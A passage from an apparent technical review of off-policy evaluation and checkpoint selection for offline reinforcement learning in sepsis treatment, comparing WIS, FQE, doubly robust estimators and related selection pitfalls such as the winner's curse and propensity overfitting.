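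Ranking policies by agreement can also put them in the wrong order. Withholding the drug from everyone matches the doctors' decision for 600 of the 1,000 patients, while giving it to everyone matches for only 400. Withholding the drug therefore has the higher agreement, even though survival is 76 per cent under that policy and 86 per cent when everyone receives the drug.

The squared difference used in the oxygen study can favour a flow that no physician chose and no record can support. Suppose half the physicians give a certain kind of patient no extra oxygen and the other half give 40 litres per minute. A recommendation of 20 litres per minute has an average squared difference of 400, while a recommendation of either 0 or 40 has one of 800. Wang and colleagues demonstrated a similar effect with recorded actions that formed four separate clusters. A standard policy model fitted to imitate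 these actions put most of its probability in the empty space between the clusters. For treatments on a continuous scale, it is safer to measure how common the recommended dose was among similar patients than how far it lies from their average dose.

Agreement with clinicians is more useful for ruling out checkpoints than for ranking them. Researchers could discard every checkpoint that often recommends treatments few similar patients received, then choose among the rest by their estimated outcomes. In the drug example, both treatments would pass this test because each has at least 400 recorded patients, so the choice between them would depend entirely on estimated outcomes.

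## Choosing a checkpoint by off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would fare under each checkpoint, so researchers can rank checkpoints by outcome instead of by training curves or agreement with doctors. Tang and Wiens adapt the usual validation routine as follows:

1. Split the patients at random into a training set and a validation set.
2. Train on the training set and save checkpoints along the way.
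3. Estimate the value of each checkpoint's policy from the validation patients' records.
4. Keep the checkpoint with the highest estimate.

The third step is the difficult one because the validation patients received the treatments their doctors chose. Each estimator handles this differently and must first learn something else from the data.

### Weighted importance sampling

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) gives the most weight to patients whose doctors did roughly what the new policy would have done. The weight of patient *j* is a product over all *L* steps of the patient's record:

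$$\rho_j=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the new policy π gives the recorded treatment, and the denominator is the probability that doctors gave it. If *G*_j is the patient's discounted sum of rewards, the estimated value is the weighted average

$$\hat v_{\text{WIS}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_j \rho_j\,G_j}{\sum_j \rho_j}$$

Researchers must first estimate the behaviour policy π_b. They can count how often doctors gave each treatment in each state if the states are discrete, or train a classifier to predict the doctors' choice if the measurements are continuous. The same estimate can be used for every checkpoint, so scoring a hundred checkpoints takes little more computation than scoring one.

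A policy that always gives the treatment with the highest Q-value assigns every other treatment a probability of zero, so a patient's weight falls to zero if the clinician chose differently even once. To avoid discarding most patients, researchers usually *soften* the policy, so that it gives the treatment with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε and spreads the remaining ε over the others.

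In the toy example, the policy after two iterations gives a vasopressor to patients in shock and fluids to stable patients. Suppose ε is 0.1, and doctors give fluids to 75 per cent of patients in either state and a vasopressor to the other 25 per cent. The validation set contains three patients, who all arrived in shock.

| Patient | Recorded treatment | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vasopressor, then fluids once stable | (0.9/0.25) × (0.9/0.75) = 4.32 | Survived (+1) |
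| 2 | Fluids | 0.1/0.75 = 0.13 | Survived (+1) |
| 3 | Vasopressor | 0.9/0.25 = 3.60 | Died (−1) |

Ignoring the discount, the estimate is (4.32 + 0.13 − 3.60)/(4.32 + 0.13 + 3.60), or about 0.11, which corresponds to 55 per cent survival. Patient 2 has little weight because the policy would have treated this patient differently. The estimate depends heavily on which patients are in the validation set. It would be 1.00 without patient 3 and −0.93 without patient 1. With only one patient, WIS returns that patient's outcome whatever the policy, as Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*.

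Longer records make the weights more extreme. Suppose a record has eighteen steps, doctors had a 50 per cent chance of choosing the treatment given at each step, and ε is 0.01. If the patient's treatment matched the policy at every step, the patient's weight is 1.98¹⁸, or about 219,000. With 25 treatments to choose from, a single disagreement divides that weight by about 2,400. A few patients can therefore determine the whole estimate. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) states that the variance of such methods grows exponentially with the number of steps.

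### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids these weights. It works like fitted Q iteration, except that the target uses the treatment the policy would give next instead of the one with the highest value:

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s'_i)\,\hat Q_{h-1}(s'_i,a')$$

After *H* iterations, the estimated value of the policy is its average Q-value in the states where the *m* validation patients started:

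$$\hat v_{\text{FQE}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_1^{(j)})\,\hat Q_H(s_1^{(j)},a)$$

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) doesn't require the behaviour policy, and it never takes a maximum over treatments, so it doesn't favour those whose values are overestimated. It must still extrapolate the value of any treatment that the policy recommends but the validation patients did not receive.

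FQE is useful only when run on new patients. In the toy example, running it on the training records would value the converged policy at 0.43 for patients in shock, as the learning algorithm did. If only 60 per cent of validation patients became stable on the vasopressor, as in the earlier variation, FQE on their records would value the same policy at about 0.04 and rank it below the fluids-only policy, at 0.20.

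The drawback is the amount of computation, because every checkpoint needs its own sequence of regressions, which must be run in order. Scoring 96 policies with 20 iterations each takes 1,920 regressions, whereas training them might take only 512 (16 runs of 32 iterations, with six checkpoints saved from each).

An alternative that takes less computation is to learn a model that predicts the next state and the reward after each treatment, and then simulate patients under each policy. The same model can be used for every checkpoint, but its errors can build up over a long simulation.

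### The weighted doubly robust estimator

The weighted doubly robust estimator (WDR) starts from the FQE estimate and corrects it with the recorded outcomes. Let *u*_t be a patient's weight up to step *t*, divided by the average of that weight over all patients, and let *V̂* be the average Q-value of the policy's treatments in a state. Then

$$\hat v_{\text{WDR}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\hat V(s_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{L}\gamma^{t-1}u_t\Big(r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)\right]$$

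where *V̂* is zero after the last step. The term in round brackets is a TD error. If the Q-values are right, these errors average out to zero. If the Q-values are wrong but the weights are right, the correction removes the mistake. With enough data, WDR therefore needs only one of the two to be correct, hence "doubly robust".

In practice both are usually somewhat wrong, and large weights multiply the errors. Suppose FQE estimates a value of 0.6 for giving a patient in shock the vasopressor, but the patient receives it and dies immediately. With a weight of 2, the correction is 2 × (−1 − 0.6) = −3.2. The patient then contributes 0.6 − 3.2 = −2.6 to the average, although no patient can score below −1.

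| Method | What it must learn first | Settings to choose in advance | Models to train for *K* policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIS | Behaviour policy | ε | 1 |
| Learned model | Next state and reward | Length of simulation | 2 |
| FQE | Q-values of each policy | Number of iterations *H* | *K* × *H* |
| WDR with FQE | Behaviour policy and Q-values of each policy | ε and *H* | *K* × *H* + 1 |

### Tests on simulated sepsis patients

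Checking these estimators requires the true value of each policy, which can't be obtained from patient records. Tang and Wiens therefore used a simulator loosely modelled on sepsis. Each simulated patient has a heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level, and may have diabetes. Antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation can each be on or off, which gives eight treatment combinations. Patients die when three or more vital signs are abnormal (reward −1), and go home when all are normal and all treatment has stopped (reward +1).

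Tang and Wiens simulated 10,000 patients for training and another 10,000 for validation, with every treatment chosen at random, and repeated the experiment ten times. They trained networks with 16 combinations of size and learning rate and saved six policies from each, after between 1 and 32 iterations, which gave 96 candidates. They then compared each method's ranking of the candidates with the true ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

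| Score used to rank the policies | Average rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| WIS | 0.74 |
| Learned model | 0.66 |
| WDR with FQE | 0.64 |
| TD error, or the learning algorithm's own Q-values | Below 0.3 in size |

The two scores that training already produces were the least useful. WIS scores were noisy and covered almost the whole range from −1 to 1 even among policies with positive true values, but they separated these policies fairly well from those with negative values. The learned model's scores were almost all close to zero but ranked the policies roughly in the right order. An estimator that poorly predicts how many patients would survive can therefore still be of some use for choosing a checkpoint.

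WDR did worse than either of the methods it combines. Tang and Wiens suggest that limited data, randomness in patients' responses and errors in the estimated behaviour policy may all have contributed.

FQE and WIS also had the lowest *regret*, the gap in true value between the best candidate and the one selected. WDR's regret sometimes exceeded 0.5, equivalent to 25 percentage points of survival. A shortlist was much more reliable than a single pick, because with every method the five highest-scoring policies nearly always included one about as good as the best candidate.

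Ranking these 96 candidates may be easier than ranking checkpoints in practice. Some had trained for only one or two iterations, too few to account for most later outcomes, so even a rough score could place them near the bottom. Someone deciding when to stop usually has to choose among more similar checkpoints.

### Choosing among the iterations of one run

A separate experiment by Tang and Wiens tests checkpoint selection more directly. The candidate policies came from successive iterations of a single training run, which lasted up to 50 iterations. They ran the experiment with both a table of 1,440 states and a neural network, and left out WDR because its results varied too much.

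With the table, selection by WIS or FQE gave a regret below 0.1, or 5 percentage points of survival, across all reasonable settings of ε and *H*. Results with the network depended more on the settings:

- WIS worked best with a small ε. A large ε means evaluating a policy that differs noticeably from the one patients would receive.
- FQE worked best with 20 iterations, and less well with fewer or more. Tang and Wiens suggest that with too many, FQE itself overfits, as in the work of Jiang and colleagues on planning horizons.
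- The learned model was the least sensitive to the length of the simulation, but its regret was higher than that of the other two and did not fall with longer simulations.

Adding validation patients steadily reduced the regret of FQE but helped the other two methods less clearly. Tang and Wiens also replaced the random treatments in the validation data with those of a near-optimal doctor who chose at random 10 per cent of the time. Regret tended to rise slightly, because these records contained less evidence about other treatments. When the data mixed random and near-optimal treatment, the median regret of WIS rose slightly, while that of FQE and the learned model stayed relatively stable.

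These results are encouraging for early stopping because, at least in this simulator, the validation records contained enough information to find a good iteration. They also show that poor settings for a stopping rule based on off-policy evaluation can lead to a worse choice.

### Two-stage selection

FQE ranks policies well but needs much more computation than WIS, which is noisy. Tang and Wiens combine them by scoring every candidate with WIS to make a shortlist, then choosing from it with FQE. With 24 of the 96 policies on the shortlist, FQE needs 480 regressions instead of 1,920. Regret was as low as with FQE alone or slightly lower. Averaging the two scores for all candidates gave similar regret to FQE alone but saved no computing time.

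The shortlist can work even if the first ranking is poor. If the first stage picks *A* of *C* candidates completely at random, the chance that they include at least one of the *B* best is

$$1-\frac{(C-A)!\,(C-B)!}{C!\,(C-A-B)!}$$

A random selection of 24 of the 96 policies has only a 25 per cent chance of including the best one, but a 77 per cent chance of including at least one of the five best and a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten best. WIS did better than random selection, so these figures understate its performance in the simulator.

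Two-stage selection lost its advantage with only 500 validation patients, probably because WIS was too noisy to produce a good shortlist. It worked well with 1,000 or more. A hospital with records of a few hundred patients may do better by running FQE on every checkpoint, if it has enough compute, or by saving fewer checkpoints.

### Why patient records are harder

The simulation favoured the estimators. When treatment was random, each of the eight treatments had a one-in-eight chance at every step, so no step could multiply a patient's weight by more than eight. In real records, a policy may recommend a treatment that doctors gave to 1 per cent of similar patients, and if a patient did receive it, that step multiplies their weight by nearly 100. Even the near-optimal simulated doctor tried every treatment at least 1 per cent of the time, whereas real records often contain no example of the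 recommended treatment in similar patients.

The simulated patients also had no missing measurements, and their recorded state included everything that affected their response to treatment. Their records ended after at most 20 steps, close to the 18 in the sepsis example. Hourly decisions over a week would produce 168 steps and far more extreme weights. Tang and Wiens acknowledge that features such as short records and complete measurements may limit how far their results apply to real data.

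Changing just one of these conditions can reverse the ranking of the estimators. Nie and colleagues used a version of the same simulator that hid the patient's glucose level and whether the patient had diabetes. They used the records of 1,000 patients to choose among 540 combinations of algorithm and settings. The best candidate had a true value of 7.86 on their scale. Selecting with WIS gave a policy worth 6.75, while selecting with the best of eight versions of FQE gave one worth 2.84. The other seven versions of FQE gave policies worth between −14 and −76.

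FQE failed because it treats the recorded state as complete. If two patients look alike in the records but only one has diabetes, FQE estimates the same value for both. WIS uses whole patient histories and doesn't need that assumption, but it does need a correct estimate of the behaviour policy. It had one here because the simulated doctors could not see glucose or diabetes either. Real doctors often act on information that the database omits, which biases WIS too.

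FQE is the stronger candidate when the state captures most of what matters, and WIS is when records are short and the policy stays close to what doctors do. If the two methods give their highest scores to very different checkpoints, at least one of them is wrong, which is a reason to look at the policies before choosing either checkpoint.

### When to stop FQE

FQE is also iterative, so using it to decide when to stop training a policy means deciding when to stop FQE too. This second decision is easier because the policy is fixed. *H* still needs to be at least the number of steps in a patient's record, and if FQE uses a neural network, running it longer can make the estimate worse.

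When Nie and colleagues extended FQE training from 20 to 50 passes through data on simulated patients with hidden diabetes and changed nothing else, the true value of the policy they chose fell from 2.84 to −20.88. At a lower learning rate, the same extension raised it from −74.26 to −14.16. The right number of passes therefore depends on the other settings, so a fixed number is not a safe rule.

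Held-out TD error is a poor way to choose between versions of FQE, for the reason Zitovsky and colleagues gave: it includes a variance that differs between candidates. A proposal from October 2026 avoids this term without the extra regressions that their own method requires. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, compare every candidate *Q*_i with every other candidate *Q*_j on *n* held-out transitions:

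$$M_{ij}=\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(Q_i-Q_j\big)(s_t,a_t)\,\Big(Q_i(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma V_i(s'_t)\Big)\right|$$

Here *V*_i is the average value that *Q*_i assigns to the policy's treatments in the next state. The method subtracts from each *M*_ij a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the two candidates. A candidate's score is its worst result against any other candidate, and the method selects the candidate with the lowest score.

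If *Q*_j is accurate, the difference *Q*_i − *Q*_j is the error of *Q*_i. Multiplying this difference by the TD error, instead of squaring the TD error, lets chance variation in the outcomes average out. In the earlier case where every Q-value is too high by 1, the average TD error is only 0.01 and its square is 0.0001, which is easy to miss. Comparing *Q*_i with an accurate *Q*_j gives 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 before the penalty, a hundred times as much.

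*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) introduced an earlier tournament whose theoretical guarantees can weaken when candidates are nearly identical, as successive iterations of FQE often are. The new method avoids this weakness, although one version needs another mathematical condition and the other needs estimated weights. On a simulated hopping robot, the version without weights was often more accurate than the earlier tournament, and on a set of standard benchmarks it did about as well. Van der Laan and colleagues did not test either version on clinical records.

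None of these methods can show that the data are sufficient. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that off-policy evaluation settings typically have to be calibrated using information from outside the data set, and that confidence intervals usually depend on modelling assumptions. Hospitals can seldom calibrate against anything except the average outcome under their own doctors. This check rules out estimators that get the average wrong, but an estimator that passes may still misjudge a policy that behaves differently from the doctors.

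### Repeating the split

A single division into training and validation patients can also mislead. Nie and colleagues illustrate this with 200 recorded sequences, of which three show the best course of action. The algorithm can learn the right policy only if at least one of the three is in the training half, and the evaluation can recognise it only if at least one is in the validation half. The chance that all three land in the same half is

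$$2\times\frac{100}{200}\times\frac{99}{199}\times\frac{98}{198}\approx 0.25$$

Researchers would choose a worse policy in a quarter of all splits, no matter how good their algorithm is. Rare but successful treatment sequences create the same risk in medicine.

Their remedy, called Split-Select-Retrain, has four steps:

1. Divide the patients at random into two halves, and repeat this several times.
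2. For each division, train every combination of algorithm and settings on one half and score it on the other.
3. Average the scores of each combination over all divisions, and select the highest.
4. Train that combination again on all the patients.

The method selects a training recipe, such as "train for 20 epochs", instead of a saved checkpoint. In the sepsis simulations, the candidate recipes for some algorithms included training for 15, 20 and 25 epochs. Selecting a recipe makes the choice less dependent on one split of the data, but it assumes that the best training length for half the patients is also right for all of them. That assumption may fail, since Jiang and colleagues found that the best planning horizon grows with the amount of data.

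In the simulator with hidden diabetes and 1,000 patients, five repeated splits led to a policy with a value of 6.75, compared with 2.40 for two splits. Five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the patients serves once as the validation set, led to a value of −1.92. It also averages over several splits, but its validation sets were much smaller, which hurts off-policy evaluation more than it hurts ordinary prediction. With 5,000 patients, a single split came closer to repeated splits but still did worse.

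Training the final policy on all the patients usually improved it when data were scarce, but this leaves nobody to test it on unless researchers set some patients aside before the first split. Lee and colleagues set patients aside in their diuretic study and chose settings over ten splits of the earlier hospital stays. They scored candidates with WIS and excluded those whose estimates used too few patients.

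They also tested their procedure with parts removed. On a scale from −100 to 100, the final policy's estimated improvement over clinicians was 1.03 with ten splits and, according to their results table, −0.04 with the worst single split. But in their discussion they attribute the −0.04 to a different change, a fixed grouping of patients into states, so the benefit of repeated splits alone is uncertain. The confidence intervals of the two figures also overlap.

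### Stopping once a policy beats the clinicians

Researchers can stop training as soon as they are reasonably sure that a policy is better than current practice, rather than looking for the best checkpoint. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, do this with a lower confidence bound. At each check, they draw a new sample of the same size from the test patients, with replacement, and estimate the policy's value on it. They repeat this up to 2,000 times and use the 5th percentile of the estimates as the lower bound. Training ends when this bound is above the average outcome under the old policy.

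Compared with picking the highest score, this rule is less likely to select a policy because of a single lucky estimate, and it can end without selecting any policy. Whether it works depends on the estimator. In a simulation of a car that has to climb a hill, the rule identified an improved policy at the fourth check when it used lower bounds from a learned model or from WDR. The WIS bound was too low to detect the improvement at any check.

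Abdelwahed and colleagues applied the rule to sepsis records from MIMIC-III, using 70 per cent of the patients for training and 30 per cent for testing. Over 20 checks, the ordinary WIS estimate rose slightly above the clinicians' average outcome, but its lower bound did not. Evaluation with the learned model detected no improvement. With WDR, both the estimate and the lower bound eventually exceeded the clinicians' result. A hospital using WDR would therefore have stopped training and considered the policy ready, while one using WIS would have continued, and the records cannot show which decision was right.

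The 95 per cent confidence level also doesn't apply to the rule as a whole. Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same test patients at every check in the sepsis study, because there were too few to divide among the checks. New patients at each check would make each bound valid by itself, but the rule would still stop at the first success, so more checks would mean more chances of a false one. If a policy is exactly as good as the clinicians throughout, and each independent check has a 5 per cent chance of a false success, the chance of at least one in 20 checks is 64 per cent. Fixing the number of checks at a small value would limit this risk.

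### Reporting an interval when records give no support

All these estimators return a number even for policies that recommend treatments almost nobody received. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, November 2026) proposes replacing that number with an interval.

ICU-Sepsis is a benchmark that turns MIMIC-III records into a table of 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment appear more than 20 times in the records. The outcomes for the rest are set by assumption. By default, a rarely recorded treatment works like the average of the well-recorded treatments in that state. In an alternative setting, the patient dies.

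The second assumption gives a lower bound on a policy's value. The first gives an upper bound if rare treatments are no better than the average of the usual ones; otherwise the upper bound is higher. The table shows the resulting survival rates for four policies, two of them from batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ).

| Policy | Rare treatments are fatal | Rare treatments work like the usual ones | Highest possible value |
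|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ, only well-recorded treatments allowed | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| BCQ without that limit | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Clinicians | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random treatment | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

Under the default assumption, random treatment looks almost as good as the clinicians' treatment, which is a reason to doubt the assumption rather than the clinicians. The interval for random treatment runs from almost no patients surviving to almost all surviving, so the well-recorded treatments provide almost no evidence about how well it works.

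Alif and colleagues count one policy as better than another only if its lowest value exceeds the other's highest. Of the comparisons in which at least one policy used rarely recorded treatments, 6.6 per cent passed this test. The share rose to 46.3 per cent when the researchers assumed that rare treatments have no hidden benefit. However, half of the comparisons that passed only under this assumption failed when the researchers allowed a hidden benefit of 9 per cent of the largest possible amount.

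They checked the method on the sepsis simulator, where the true ranking is known. When the frequencies for well-recorded treatments were exact, none of the 152,237 comparisons that passed the test was wrong. When they estimated those frequencies from simulated records, as any real study must do from its own records, about one in ten was wrong. The interval accounts for what is unknown about rare treatments but not for sampling noise in the common ones.

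The same test could help choose a checkpoint, although Alif and colleagues did not design it for that. Suppose an early checkpoint has an interval from 0.79 to 0.80, and a later one from 0.70 to 0.82. The later checkpoint might score higher under one assumption, but the records can't show that it is better, so keeping the early one would be the cautious choice.

Bias in the records can produce a wrong answer even when the evaluation gives a single value instead of an interval. In the earlier example of a drug for low blood pressure, both treatments have ample support, so each policy gets a single value, but the harmful policy still scores higher.

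## How choosing the best score overfits the score

An off-policy estimate can be right on average for every checkpoint and still be too high for the one researchers select. The usual guarantees apply to a policy fixed before anyone looks at the validation patients' data.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose 50 checkpoints are equally good, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest score exceeds the checkpoints' true value by about 0.22. With rewards of +1 for survival and −1 for death, that score overstates the survival rate by about 11 percentage points.

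In practice the errors are correlated, because researchers score every checkpoint on the same validation patients. An unusually healthy group of patients raises all the scores together, which gives no checkpoint an advantage. If σ is the standard deviation of the errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the best of *m* scores is too high on average by

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_m$$

where *e*_m is the average maximum of *m* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500. The table shows the result for σ = 0.1.

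| Correlation between errors | 10 checkpoints | 50 checkpoints | 500 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Neighbouring checkpoints from one run usually recommend similar treatments, so their scores are highly correlated, and selecting the best score inflates it less than if the scores were independent. The correlation falls as the policies diverge, because WIS then relies on different patients to score each one. Researchers can estimate the correlation by resampling the validation patients with replacement a few hundred times and rescoring every checkpoint each time. Even when the correlation is high, all fifty scores can be too high or too low together.

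Selection is still useful when some checkpoints really are better. If true values vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the errors are independent as before, the best of 50 scores is about 0.25 above the average checkpoint's true value. About 0.05 of that difference is real improvement and 0.20 is error, so it makes sense to keep the selected checkpoint but not to report the score used to select it.

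Statisticians call this optimism the *winner's curse*. The usual remedy is to evaluate the selected policy on new data, but *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this can fail if the evaluation relies on a predictive model. The paper simulated assigning refugees to cities so that no assignment could beat a random one, yet standard model-based evaluation reported employment gains of around 60 per cent.

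Two models trained on separate data can make the same mistake. Flexible models pull their estimates towards an average where data are sparse. The model used to choose the policy and the model used to evaluate it may therefore both score a harmful treatment as acceptable if doctors rarely gave it. Because FQE is model-based, running it on new patients removes error due to chance in the original sample but not this shared error. Bastani and colleagues prefer importance weighting on held-out data with known treatment probabilities, but hospital records don't provide those probabilities.

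Evaluating a policy with the same model that produced it is worse still. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) did this for a sepsis policy in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using a scale from −100 to 100. The model's estimate was about 70, but a policy under which nobody died would have scored only about 50, given their discount factor and the average length of stay.

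### The AI Clinician's 500 models

Komorowski and colleagues chose their sepsis policy, the AI Clinician, from 500 candidates because it had the highest 95 per cent lower confidence bound on its score. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, they trained each candidate on a random 80 per cent (13,666) of the MIMIC-III admissions and scored it by weighted importance sampling on the other 20 per cent (3,417), using bootstrap resampling to obtain the bound. They then tested the chosen policy on a second database.

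The paper calls the 20 per cent a validation set in one figure and a test set in another. It was validation data, because it was used to choose the model. The methods section also refers to "various selections" of the 80 per cent, which suggests that the split changed from model to model. If so, a model could score best partly because its validation patients were more likely to survive.

The lower bound penalises noisy scores but doesn't account for how many policies are compared. If all 500 policies were equally good and their errors independent, the highest estimate would be about 3.0 standard errors too high on average. A one-sided 95 per cent bound subtracts only about 1.6 standard errors, so the highest lower bound would still average about 1.4 standard errors above the policies' true value. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the highest lower bound would be below the true value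 on average.

Komorowski and colleagues reported that the best lower bound consistently exceeded the clinicians' upper bound once they had built enough models. This is weak evidence, because the best lower bound cannot fall as models are added. They compared it with the highest clinicians' value across the models, which selection also inflates, but probably by less because estimates for the clinicians' policy are less noisy.

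They also held one policy fixed and scored it with 500 different estimates of the behaviour policy. The lower bound on its score exceeded the upper bound on the clinicians' score for 66.4 per cent of the estimates. They acknowledged that their selection procedure discarded models whose poor scores were due to this variation.

The second database is the strongest part of the design. The selection described in the paper did not use its patients, so choosing among the 500 candidates did not inflate the policy's score there. A researcher using only the first database could get a valid bound by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. For an overall error rate of 5 per cent, each bound would need to be 3.1 standard errors below its estimate with 50 checkpoints, and 3.7 with 500 candidates. This correction is stricter than necessary when the scores are highly correlated.

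### Running out of comparable patients

The errors in the opening example were all the same size. In a real training run they usually grow, because the policy moves away from what doctors did and the data contain fewer patients whose histories resemble those its treatments would produce.

If a policy always gives the same treatment in a given state, only patients treated that way at every step show directly how it performs. For example, a test set might have 2,900 patients with eighteen steps each, and the policy might agree with their doctors at 90 per cent of steps. If agreement is independent across steps, the expected number of patients who match the policy completely is 2,900 × 0.9¹⁸, or about 435. The last column below gives the standard error of estimated survival when 9 per cent of patients die.

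| Agreement per step | Patients who match throughout | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,152 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 435 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 52 | 4 |
| 70% | 5 | 13 |

There is almost no direct evidence about results over a whole stay, even for a policy that changes only three decisions in ten.

Agreement is not independent from step to step, and complete matches are more common in short stays. Of Gottesman and colleagues' 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 were treated as the learned policy recommended at every step. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment in each state fully matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

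For this reason, limiting a policy to treatments that doctors sometimes gave doesn't ensure that researchers can evaluate it. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues noted in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics, that in 513 of 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended treatment. This gives some protection against extrapolation, but if exactly 5 per cent of patients matched the policy at each step, only one in 8,000 would match for three steps in a row.

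#### Effective sample size

Softening the policy gives every patient some weight, so counting patients with non-zero weights no longer shows how much evidence there is. The *effective sample size* does. It is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry about as much information as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j \rho_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \rho_j^2}$$

Here ρ_j is the importance weight of patient *j*. If 100 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one patient has a weight of 50 and the other 99 have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 149²/2,599, or about 8.5.

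The effective sample size depends only on the weights, as *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) points out, so researchers can compute it without looking at outcomes. It falls as the policy moves away from recorded practice, so they can use it to limit training. They can set the minimum from the precision the study needs. To estimate survival with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points when mortality is 9 per cent, the effective sample size must be about 0.09 × 0.91/0.015², or 364. Researchers could save checkpoints throughout the run and consider only those with an effective sample size above 364.

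Without such a limit, selection favours the checkpoints with the least evidence. Suppose 25 early checkpoints have an effective sample size of 364, 25 later ones have 15, and all 50 are equally good. The standard errors of their scores, on the scale from −1 to 1, are about 0.03 and 0.15. If the errors are independent, the highest early score is too high by about 0.06 on average and the highest late score by about 0.29, so the selected checkpoint is almost always a late one.

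This pattern appears in sepsis data. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) scored many candidate policies by weighted importance sampling (WIS), on a scale where 100 means every patient survives. Scores were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and declined as it increased. They therefore set a minimum effective sample size and chose the highest-scoring policy above it.

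They set the minimums by hand, separately for each length of time step, because they knew of no standard criterion. Shorter steps give a policy more chances to disagree with doctors. On validation data, the effective sample size reached over 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps.

A policy that meets a minimum effective sample size on the validation patients may fall below it on new ones. Sun and Tang selected 16 policies using a neural network as the behaviour policy in training, and nine of them fell below their minimum on the test patients. One had passed a minimum of 70, but its effective sample size on the test patients was 2.2. Its estimated survival of 96.9 per cent, compared with 94.1 for the clinicians, therefore rested on the evidence of about two patients. With a nearest-neighbour estimate of the behaviour policy in training, only two of 16 policies fell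 below the minimum. Researchers therefore need to check the effective sample size again on the test patients and report it with the score.

Small effective samples also make bootstrap confidence bounds unreliable. If five patients carry nearly all the weight and all five survived, resampling them cannot produce a death, so the lower bound on survival stays near 100 per cent. The exact 95 per cent lower bound for five survivors out of five is 55 per cent. With 9 per cent mortality, all five would survive 62 per cent of the time.

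The shortage also affects doubly robust estimators. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) explains that when a policy always gives one treatment and the doctor chose another, the weight becomes zero, so the recorded outcome no longer corrects the model's prediction. The estimate for that patient is then largely that prediction.

### Scoring well by avoiding the sickest patients

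A large effective sample size can still leave out the patients who matter most. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients who each need one treatment decision, 800 are moderately ill and 95 per cent of them survive, while 200 are severely ill and half survive. Overall survival is 86 per cent. A new policy recommends the treatments the doctors gave to the moderately ill, but for the severely ill it recommends a drug combination that none of the 200 received.

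All 200 severely ill patients get a weight of zero. If the other 800 have equal weights, WIS estimates survival at 95 per cent, with an effective sample size of 800. If the new combination lowers survival among the severely ill to 30 per cent, overall survival under the policy is 82 per cent. The policy is worse than the doctors but scores nine points higher because the zero weights exclude the patients who were most likely to die.

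Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, named this kind of error *propensity overfitting*. An algorithm can improve its score by changing how much weight the records receive, without finding better actions. The paper examines this error in the simpler estimator that divides by the number of records instead of the sum of the weights. If all rewards are negative, a policy can get a perfect score of zero under that estimator by choosing actions that appear nowhere in the data.

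Their remedy was to divide by the sum of the weights, as WIS does. A policy then can't raise its score by reducing every weight equally, but it can still do so by reducing the weights of patients with bad outcomes, as in the example of the severely ill.

#### An estimate of 1 when the best possible value is 0

*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) gives an extreme example with one decision per case. In medical terms, there are many types of patient and a long list of treatments. For half the types, one treatment earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. For the remaining types, half the treatments earn −1 and the rest earn −5. Each type is equally common, so the best possible policy has an average value of (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

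The data set has fewer records than there are treatments, and only one record has a reward of 1. An algorithm that maximises the WIS score keeps the recorded treatment for that patient's type. For every other patient type in the data, it chooses a treatment that no recorded patient of that type received. All the weight then falls on the record with a reward of 1, so the estimated value is 1. For the sicker half of patients, the policy may have chosen treatments with a reward of −5 when −1 was available.

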